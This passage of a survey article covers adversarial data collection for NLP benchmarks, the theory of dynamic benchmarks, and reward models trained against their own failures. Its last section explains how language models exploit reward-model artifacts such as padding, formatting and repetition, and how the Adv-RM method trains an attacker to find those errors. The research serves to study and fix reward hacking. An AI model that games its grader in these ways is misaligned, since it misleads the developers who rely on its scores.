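Models also seem to have learned the habits of individual writers. Part of the test set comes from people who wrote nothing in the training set. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 32.8% on the whole test set and 33.7% on this part. After training, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%, so its gain was almost a quarter smaller on examples from unfamiliar writers. The researchers call the difference negligible, but BERT and XLNet also showed gaps of three to five points.

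Tests from other sources give a mixed picture:

| Test | RoBERTa without ANLI | RoBERTa with ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Misleading negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| SNLI-hard | 84.5% | 84.7% |

The large gain came in numerical reasoning, which the early writers favored as a subject. The last three tests target known artifacts, and accuracy on them hardly changed. Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests where ANLI was particularly useful, but RoBERTa did about as well on both without it. RoBERTa seems to have gained new skills from ANLI without becoming much less dependent on old shortcuts.

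### How later models score

ANLI has lasted longer than SWAG, which BERT nearly solved within months. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including Llama 3.1 405B, without training them for the task. With a few worked examples in the prompt, none scored above 70% on round 3 of ANLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report newer results, averaged over the three rounds:

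| Model | ANLI |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning, on a subset | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 57.7% |
| Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa | 56.1% |

Only RoBERTa was trained on ANLI. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, and every tested model except Grok answered without reasoning first, so current AI can score higher than this.

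The same experiments suggest that ANLI has fewer surface clues than MNLI. With all nouns deleted, the seven language models that answered directly kept 14–29% of their above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 36–70% on MNLI. This gap could also arise because ANLI's hypotheses depend more on the people, places and dates in its long passages, so deleting the nouns removes more of the information required to judge them.

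### Objections to collecting data this way

Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. One is that progress could be cyclical, with writers concentrating on the latest weakness while the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. They recommend testing each new model on all earlier rounds and on good ordinary test sets.

The examples may also be too specific to the model in the loop. Even after training on all three rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa did worse than XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, which had used RoBERTa to select examples. Dynabench therefore began a fourth round with two differently designed models as joint targets. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that this can't guarantee the data will be useful for future models, but they hope that good current models, taken together, have similar weaknesses.

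Another risk is unnatural language, since people trying to fool a model don't write the way they normally would. In Dynabench's sentiment analysis task, some workers edited sentences from real reviews and others wrote their own from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied.

An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Each round is also likely to cost more than the last, because a better model takes more attempts to fool. Kiela and colleagues consider the extra cost worthwhile if the examples are more useful and the tests last longer.

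They also warn that training only on adversarial examples can make a model worse on ordinary ones, and advise mixing the two.

### A randomized comparison with ordinary questions

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured that harm in a single round of collection. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers. They earned $0.75 for the five, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

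Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups' questions should come from the task they were given. The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for instance, one set got those two, a second got two random questions from the people trying to fool BERT, and a third got two random ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set of about 11,300 questions:

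| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions by people trying to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP (arithmetic, also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA (trivia) | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
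| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests but lowered them on other tests, and the drop was larger for BERT. On nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it, by more than ten points on six of them.

Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT was not clearly better than choosing questions at random from the same writers, even on the adversarial tests. On the other five tests, RoBERTa scored two to six points lower with the questions that fooled BERT. Wrong answers in the data may be one reason, since checkers examined only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong answer is more likely to count as having fooled the model.

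The questions also covered different subjects. In the sets built around BERT's failures, 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial questions and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers rarely earned a bonus by asking about them. Questions requiring numerical reasoning were more common among the adversarial ones, which fits the gain on DROP. The writers had shifted the training data toward BERT's weaknesses and away from questions that are common in other tests.

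Mixing adversarial questions with existing ones helped, as Kiela and colleagues expected. Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set. On the test written to fool RoBERTa, the model then scored 24.6% when its training set included a random sample of adversarial questions and 16.1% when it included ordinary ones instead. The adversarially trained model's disadvantage on TriviaQA shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3, but on SearchQA it was still 5.4 points.

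### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

A single round of examples may rely on a narrow set of tricks and could do harm, but many rounds against an improving model might eventually cover most of what the task requires. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever, Michael Faraday's childhood and an unscrupulous baseball owner. They also reduced the labels to two, entailed and not entailed.

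They collected hypotheses in three separate arms:

- **No model.** Workers wrote hypotheses in the ordinary way.
- **Fixed model.** Workers tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round. It had trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER.
- **Updated model.** Workers started against that same model, but the researchers trained it further after each round on everything this arm had collected.

Each arm produced 550 hypotheses per round, spread evenly over the paragraphs, for a total of 11,000. No worker took part in more than one arm. Workers wrote ten hypotheses about a paragraph at a time, and those writing against a model saw its prediction after each one. Other workers then labeled every hypothesis without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept a hypothesis if the first three labelers agreed or, when they didn't, if four out of five did. This left between 6,900 and 7,700 hypotheses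 in each arm.

The main test consisted of about 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote them without using a model. The researchers removed 21 that crowdworkers often labeled differently, then used new votes to measure human accuracy, which was 93.2%.

After each round, they trained RoBERTa on all the data each arm had produced so far. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then its benefit leveled off. After 20 rounds, the updated-model arm had the highest accuracy, 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary arm, which implies that the ordinary arm's accuracy was about 79%. The fixed-model arm finished in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. Writers fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success against the fixed one stayed roughly constant.

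Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because collecting more ordinary data had stopped helping much.

The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a model that nobody had tried to fool. ALBERT reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The gain of 2.7 points from ordinary to updated-model data is about half of RoBERTa's, so part of RoBERTa's improvement probably came from correcting weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

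### What happened to the artifacts

Wallace and colleagues report that adversarial data contains fewer artifacts. They measured how well a hypothesis-only model predicts the labels, and how often a hypothesis is entailed when more than 90% of its words come from the paragraph. Both figures depend on how common each label is, so the table also includes the share of each label:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
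|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Always choosing "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Difference | 16.9 points | 13.0 points | 15.1 points |
| Entailed, with high word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed, all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Difference | 12.7 points | 5.5 points | 1.9 points |

Giving writers a model to fool lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by about six points, but updating the model brought no further reduction. Part of the drop comes from more evenly balanced labels. The hypothesis-only model's advantage over always guessing the most common label shrank by only 1.8 points in the updated-model arm. With at most 1,000 held-out hypotheses per arm, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that 20 rounds of updating removed this artifact or gave the expected protection against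 overused tricks.

However, the hypothesis-only score probably overstates the artifacts in all three arms. A model trained on nearly 700 labeled statements about each paragraph can learn some of the paragraph's content without reading it. For example, after enough statements about Faraday's family, it may learn that he was the third of four children. Learning such facts can raise the model's score, even though they aren't artifacts of careless writing.

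The results for word overlap are more encouraging, since this artifact nearly disappeared when examples were written against an updated model. In the ordinary data, hypotheses with high overlap were entailed 12.7 points more often than hypotheses in general. The gap was 5.5 points in examples written against a fixed model and 1.9 points in those written against an updated one.

But removing the shortcut from the new data did not stop the model from relying on it elsewhere. HANS tests for this shortcut, and models trained on the three arms did about equally well on it, and no better than the original model, which had seen none of the new data. The same was true on MNLI. The original model had trained on more than 900,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI, and 7,000 balanced examples about ten paragraphs were probably too few to change what it had learned from them.

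### Coverage instead of cleanliness

Wallace and colleagues attribute the updated-model arm's better results mainly to more varied and difficult examples, which could explain those results even if updating the model did not make the hypotheses much cleaner. The updated-model arm had 25,600 different word pairs in its hypotheses, compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of the ordinary arm. Its sentences were less similar to one another, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds, which did not happen in the other arms.

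Some of the variety comes from length. Hypotheses in the updated-model arm averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 in the ordinary arm, and longer sentences contain more word pairs. But the basic explanation is plausible. A model can benefit from seeing more kinds of inference even if the data still contains artifacts, much as ANLI improved numerical reasoning without helping on misleading overlap. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants an accurate model. But improving a model is not the same as removing artifacts, and a hypothesis-only model that does far better than chance is still a problem for anyone using the data as a test.

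It is also unclear how much the models learned beyond the ten paragraphs. With so many hypotheses about each one, a model may have learned which facts and misunderstandings matter in those texts, and the expert test used the same texts. The flat scores on HANS and MNLI are what one would expect if much of the learning was specific to those texts. Wallace and colleagues deliberately used few paragraphs so that models would improve quickly and 20 small rounds could stand in for a much larger project. This substitution works only if covering ten paragraphs thoroughly resembles covering language in general. ANLI used 10,776 passages, and its gain on an outside test of numerical reasoning suggests that some skills transfer at a larger scale, but it ran for only three rounds.

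The small number of paragraphs may also explain why these results differ so much from those of Kaushik and colleagues, whose training sets were larger than any of the three arms but had only three or four questions per passage. The fixed-model arm eventually beat ordinary data too, so updating the model can't fully explain the reversal after round four, and the number of examples per paragraph probably also mattered. Neither study found a general benefit from adversarial data when testing models on unrelated ordinary texts.

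More rounds might not have changed this. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 because accuracy on held-out data was leveling off. The best RoBERTa model still scored almost nine points below people on the expert test.

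## What mathematical theory says about many rounds

The longest experiment with dynamic adversarial data collection ran for only 20 rounds and covered ten paragraphs. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study the same cycle mathematically for any number of rounds, assuming that annotators find every mistake. They prove that three rounds can reduce error sharply but that further rounds may bring very little improvement.

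### The model

The theory describes data as distributions, which specify how often each example occurs, so it ignores the limits of small samples.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The target distribution: all the examples a classifier should handle, as often as they occur |
| D₀ | The starting data, which may underrepresent some kinds of example |
| Dₜ | The data in round t |
| hₜ | The classifier fitted to Dₜ |
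| ε | The fitting error: hₜ mislabels at most this share of Dₜ |
| Fₜ | All the examples in D that hₜ gets wrong, in the proportions in which they occur there |

Each round fits hₜ to Dₜ, collects the failures Fₜ and mixes them in:

Dₜ₊₁ = equal mix of D₀, F₀, F₁, …, Fₜ

F₀ therefore makes up half of D₁, even if h₀ fails on only 1% of the target. At the end, all the classifiers decide each example by majority vote. The measure of success is how often this vote is wrong on D. Even if the error ε is low, the failures could include the cases that matter most in practice.

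The theory idealizes annotators, who in practice miss failures and don't find them in the right proportions. Shirali and colleagues point out that such idealizations make their negative results stronger but make it less clear how far their positive results can guide practice.

### Three rounds

Suppose first that fitting is perfect, so ε is 0, and that some available classifier labels all of D correctly. Then hₜ makes no mistakes on Dₜ, which contains every mistake of the earlier classifiers, so no two classifiers share a mistake. With three classifiers, at most one can be wrong about any example, so the majority vote is always right.

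The individual classifiers may be much worse. Each one that is wrong on more than a fraction α of the target increases the share of the target that the data covers by more than α, which can happen at most 1/α times. So at most ten classifiers can have an error above 10%, but the latest could be one of them.

Real training leaves some errors. If the starting data match the target, ε limits the mistakes as follows:

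- h₀ is wrong on at most ε of D.
- D₁ is half D and half F₀, so h₁ is wrong on at most 2ε of either half.
- D₂ has three equal parts, so h₂ is wrong on at most 3ε of any part.

The vote fails only if at least two classifiers are wrong. This happens to h₀ and h₁ together at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the time, to h₀ and h₂ at most 3ε², and to h₁ and h₂ at most 6ε². Adding these gives

error of the vote ≤ 11ε²

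If the starting data differ from the target, the limit rises to 11ε² + 8εd. To find d, take each pair of available classifiers and compare how often the two disagree on D₀ with how often they disagree on D; d is the largest difference for any pair. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.3, the vote is wrong at most about 2.5% of the time, while h₀ alone could be wrong up to 31% of the time.

The constant in front of ε² matters. When ε is 0.1, ε² is 0.01, but the proven limit on the error is 0.11, slightly worse than the 0.1 for h₀ alone. This limit is too pessimistic because a classifier can't make all its allowed errors on every part of the data at once. Accounting for this lowers the limit to 6ε², or 0.06.

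### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that, for any number of rounds, the vote's error can stay at or above ε²/8. Their construction is easiest to follow with ε = 0.1 and a target of 800 equally common examples.

Suppose h₀ gets examples 1 to 20 wrong. Each later classifier, starting with h₁, gets example 1 wrong again, along with 19 new ones. Example 1 makes up a twentieth of each failure set, so missing it gives a classifier an error of about 5% on its data, well within the 10% allowed. All the classifiers get example 1 wrong, so their vote is wrong on it too, and the vote's error is 1/800, or ε²/8.

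After 20 rounds, the data consist of D₀ and 20 failure sets, each with less than 5% of the weight. A new classifier can repeat all of h₀'s mistakes and still be wrong on only about 9.4% of the data. Each new failure set reduces the weight of the older ones, until a classifier can get one of them wrong and still have a low overall error. Later classifiers can therefore keep repeating old mistakes instead of making new ones, without the vote ever improving.

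Dilution can also bring back an artifact. Suppose an artifact gives the right label for 99% of the target, and h₀ relies on it completely. F₀ then contains only examples on which the artifact is wrong. If the later classifiers' failures have nothing to do with the artifact, it is right for 99% of those:

| Failure sets in the data | Share of the data in which the artifact is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
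| 1 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90% |

After one round, the artifact no longer helps predict the label, but after ten rounds a classifier that uses only the artifact is again within the 10% allowance. If a classifier does rely on the artifact, the examples it gets wrong are added to the data as counterexamples, so the artifact can repeatedly lose and regain its predictive value.

Better proportions can help in practice. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write inference examples. They then retrained RoBERTa on the examples RoBERTa got wrong, if three other models agreed on the label. RoBERTa scored 90.5% on SNLI after training on these failures alone, 90.8% with equal numbers of failures and original examples, and 92.6% with one original example for every four failures. But no choice of proportions rules out the worst case,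 because the ε²/8 result holds for any weights in the mix and in the vote.

### A two-level design

Shirali and colleagues found a design with a lower error that replaces single classifiers with three-round benchmarks. The first benchmark produces a vote, g₀, and annotators collect examples that g₀ gets wrong. The second benchmark starts from a mix of these examples and D₀, and produces g₁. The third starts from D₀ and the failures of both votes, and produces g₂. The final answer is the majority vote of g₀, g₁ and g₂. The full design takes nine rounds of fitting, one after another.

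The error is then of order ε³ if the starting data resemble the target:

| Design | Order of the error | At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants | Proven limit at ε = 0.1 | Proven limit at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | ε | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Three rounds | ε² | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| Two levels | ε³ | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.0005 |

The paper's proven limits on error are 11ε² for three rounds and 543ε³ for two levels, so the two-level design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. Its error can reach ε³/2 in the worst case, so no proof could improve on the order ε³.

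The error is of order ε³, not the ε⁴ that squaring it at each level would give, because annotators always collect failures from the original target, where g₀'s mistakes are rare. The second benchmark's starting data includes those mistakes, but the data added later contains few more examples of them, so g₁ may still be wrong on up to a fraction 9ε of them. Since g₀'s own error is of order ε², multiplying the two gives order ε³.

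### The comparison with boosting

Boosting, a family of methods for combining mediocre classifiers into an accurate one, does not stall this way. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) introduced a construction that also takes a vote of three classifiers. The second trains on data reweighted so that the first is right half the time, and the third trains only on examples where the first two disagree. If each classifier has an error of at most α on its own data, the vote's error is at most 3α² − 2α³, which is 0.028 when α is 0.1. Replacing each of the three classifiers with such a vote lowers the bound to 0.0023, and further repetitions can reach any accuracy. Each repetition filters the reweighted data from the level above, whereas the two-level benchmark always returns to the original target.

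AdaBoost, a later method, adds one classifier at a time and changes the weight of every example. If each classifier has an error of 10%, an example it gets wrong gains a factor of nine in weight over an example it gets right. After three misses in a row, example 1 from the construction above would weigh 729 times as much as an example that every classifier got right, so later classifiers could not keep ignoring it. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues adapt this method to dynamic collection and limit the error after t rounds to

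error ≤ exp(−(1 − 2ε)² × t / 2)

With ε = 0.1, this falls below ε²/8 after 21 rounds and continues toward zero.

Shirali and colleagues still consider the method impractical. It requires exact weights for all possible examples, including easy ones, and a way to draw examples from the target. People who write sentences to fool a model provide neither. The appendix also describes a method that needs only the current model's failures, but its guarantee weakens as the number of possible inputs grows, so it would guarantee almost nothing for a task that accepts any sentence.

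### Noisy labels

All these limits assume that some classifier can label every example correctly. Shirali and colleagues also consider a target in which a fraction δ of the examples have random labels. No classifier can do better than chance on those examples, so ε here means the error above the lowest possible error.

If δ = 10%, ε = 1%, and the starting data match the target, the first classifier is wrong on half of the randomly labeled examples, or 5% of the target, and on at most another 1% of the target elsewhere. At least 83% of its failures therefore have random labels. Failures make up half of D₁, so the share of randomly labeled examples rises from 10% to at least 47%. In D₂ it is at least 55%.

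Under the general theorem, when δ is larger than ε, these examples make up a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Wrong labels build up in filtered test sets for the same reason, but here they also displace examples a classifier could learn from. The theorem assumes that nobody checks the labels, and the label checks in the 20-round experiment probably prevented much of this effect.

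Boosting is also vulnerable to label noise. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, compared four boosting algorithms on data with randomly corrupted labels. BrownBoost and RobustBoost did significantly better than AdaBoost. But better algorithms can't solve the problem completely. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that when the noise rate varies across examples, no general-purpose boosting algorithm can guarantee an error much below the highest rate, even if the average rate is far lower.

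### The simulations

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. To guarantee that a perfect solution existed, they trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it labeled correctly, 73% of the photos and 68% of the sentence pairs. They then trained new networks of the same design in rounds, mixing each network's failures back in with equal weights. They repeated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

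The vote's average error leveled off above zero on both datasets, though it fluctuated more on SNLI. On CIFAR-10, the spread between runs stayed about the same from round to round, and Shirali and colleagues conclude that good and bad runs stay that way. But in their appendix, the vote's error after four rounds hardly predicted its error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18), which casts doubt on this conclusion.

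A better predictor was how closely a run resembled the theoretical worst case. Shirali and colleagues measured this by taking the examples that two classifiers both got wrong and calculating how many the vote also got wrong. Early values of this score correlated with the final error at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. Some of this correlation may be automatic, since a vote that makes more mistakes will tend to share more of them with any pair of classifiers. Still, the simulations make it plausible that shared mistakes limit the vote's accuracy outside the worst case too. The simulations used only small networks, tested on the examples used to train them.

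### Why the 20-round experiment kept improving

In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, RoBERTa kept improving long after the third round. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that progress will stall for some tasks and some sequences of classifiers. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's institute (the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), likewise says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

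RoBERTa's error was also far above the theoretical floor. It was 15.6% after 20 rounds, while the floor, ε²/8, is only about 3% even at ε = 0.5, the error rate of guessing between two labels. The leveling off around round 20 is therefore not evidence for the theorem.

The theory's three-round result applies to a vote among separate classifiers, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested one model trained on all the data so far. The theoretical guarantee for a single classifier is much weaker. Even with perfect fitting, up to ten classifiers in the sequence could have errors above 10%, so slow progress over many rounds is unsurprising.

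The theory also assumes that annotators find all of a classifier's failures in one round, whereas a round against the updated model in the experiment added only about 350 usable hypotheses, including many that the model had labeled correctly. Later rounds could therefore help simply by providing more examples.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory limits the error on a fixed target distribution but doesn't address artifacts. If an artifact gives the right label for 99.9% of the target, a vote that relies only on the artifact has an error of 0.1%. That matches the figure for the two-level design at ε = 0.1, yet the vote would fail on any test where the artifact gives the wrong label. A low error rules out reliance on the artifact only if the target contains enough counterexamples.

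The target also stays the same however the classifiers change. In practice, people may respond to a classifier, as when spammers rewrite messages that a filter has blocked. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a theory in which the data depend on the model in use. Repeated retraining converges if

s < γ / β

Here s measures how much the data shift when the model's parameters change, β measures how strongly that shift affects the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If sβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the final model. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

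Deep networks generally don't meet this condition, because their training loss has many low points instead of one. Even when retraining converges, the final model is only the best one for the data that its own use produces, and a different model might have a lower error on the data that its own use would produce. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, so it doesn't cover an opponent who keeps finding new attacks on an unchanged model.

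## Reward models and graders trained against their own failures

A reward model is under this kind of adversarial pressure in normal use. It scores a language model's outputs, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model will probably produce more of it. Developers can look for such answers, add them to the reward model's training data and retrain it, much as researchers collect examples that fool a classifier.

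### How a reward model picks up artifacts

Training usually starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. The reward model R gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

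A reward model can therefore give points for any feature that is more common in the preferred answers, whether or not it was the reason for the choice. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and length is the only predictive feature the reward model finds. It will give longer answers an average advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Some of this advantage is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. But if the typical difference was 50 words and the reward model learned a fixed bonus per word, 500 words of padding would add about 4 points, and the formula would predict that people prefer the padded answer 98% of the time. Few training pairs contradict this prediction, because people and models rarely write answers with that much padding. Headings, lists and bold text can become artifacts in the same way.

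On a benchmark, a leftover artifact affects only the questions that happen to contain it. In training, it can affect far more. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's answers is a bad one that the reward model scores above every good answer. This would barely change the reward model's accuracy on random answers. But developers often use best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score:

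| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the bad kind wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Reinforcement learning can amplify the error further, because each update makes the overrated answers more common in the next batch.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can raise its score from a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against each one and checked the results with the gold model.

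The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers described the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original one, so it measures how much the answers have changed. α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. In the best-of-n formula, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to its starting value when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

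Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores, but a penalty for moving away from the original language model had only the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' work as its closest predecessor.

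Using a gold model makes such experiments affordable but hides some artifacts. If the gold model overrates long answers, padding counts as a real improvement. These experiments can show how a reward model diverges from the gold model that labeled its data, but not which artifacts it would learn from human labels.

### Adversarial training step by step

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to find a reward model's errors deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, compares the reward model under attack (the target) with a second reward model. In their simulated experiments, the two differed only in the random order of their training data. Each round works like this:

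1. Train a language model to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores poorly.
2. Keep the answers that score above average with the target and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.
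5. Attack the new reward model.

In step 1, the attacking language model earns

R₁ − λ × R₂, if R₁ is above the threshold T

R₁ − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's. The threshold T is the average score the target gives to an ordinary language model's answers to the same prompt. C is a penalty large enough that answers below the threshold always earn less than those above it. The weight λ is above 1, so a low score from the second model counts for more than a very high score from the target.

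The invented scores below show how this works with λ = 2 and T = 0:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Bad, but only the target overrates it | 1.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Bad, but both models overrate it | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Bad, and both models recognize this | −1.0 | −1.5 | the penalty |

The attacker learns to write answers of the second kind. It is not rewarded for writing the third kind, so the method can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

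Nobody checks the labels in step 3. The method assumes that an answer is bad if the two models strongly disagree about it. In a simulated test, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the attacker's answers (−0.70). The assumption therefore seems reasonable for extreme disagreement, which is the only kind the method uses.

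The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge a sample of 50 pairs of answers for each attack method. With Adv-RM, people agreed that the target reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target. Optimizing a language model against the target for too long, without a second reward model, worked only 18% to 24% of the time. One reward model overrated repetition, another nonsense inside long answers, and the third missing punctuation. Attacks rarely transferred between models, so a list of one model's artifacts is of little use for predicting another's.

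Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of retraining, when the attack no longer worked. A further round brought little gain. Language models trained with the retrained reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the language models worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

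The attack's failure is weak evidence of convergence, because SWAG's filter also ran until its own adversary stopped succeeding. The longer period of useful training is better evidence, because ordinary reinforcement learning searches for errors differently from the attack. But it mainly shows that the errors took longer to do damage. In the simulated experiments, the best gold score any language model reached improved only slightly. The early stop is largely unrelated to the three-round bound, which applies to a vote among classifiers.

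### Four rounds of new preferences

Developers can also find a reward model's errors through ordinary training. They collect comparisons of the current language model's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimize the language model again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with small models, using a gold model instead of people to compare the answers. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

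The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. In later rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance if the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each time. Gains flattened after three rounds for most designs, and all designs still showed some overoptimization after four.

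Comparing average scores also missed part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, which can reveal errors among the few highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions grew further apart again once the language model had moved far enough from its original version. The gap grew fastest in the first round, so repetition reduced the problem without removing it.

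The researchers tried three ways of using the data from earlier rounds, and training on all of it worked best. A mixture of old and new data worked only slightly better than the same amount of the newest data. The main benefit of keeping everything therefore probably came from having more data rather than from including old failures.

Restarting the language model also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's language model, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. In one such design, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Correcting the reward model does not necessarily undo what the language model learned from the reward model's errors.

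### Correcting one bias at a time

If a reward model overrates length, the simplest correction is to subtract points for each extra word. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction in methods that have no separate reward model. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but the paper concludes that it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. This fits the partial-coverage theory, in which removing one shortcut can expose another, but the result does not show which bias, if any, grew in place of length.

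Measuring such a shift requires testing many biases together. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They tested 18 judges, including reward models and language models that explain their verdicts. For most biases, they rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained an irrelevant but appealing feature, such as a citation or a confident tone, and the better answer lost it. They then calculated the share of originally correct judgments that became wrong.

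Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted this sensitivity poorly. Two reward models had accuracies of about 83%, but one changed 23.3% of its correct judgments and the other 11.4%. Length, position and attractive formatting still biased many judges, although researchers have known about these biases for years.

The results also include an older and a newer version of Skywork, a reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

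| Bias | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Confident tone | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Specific details | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Agreement with the user | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Mention of the writer's race | 24.0% | 21.1% |

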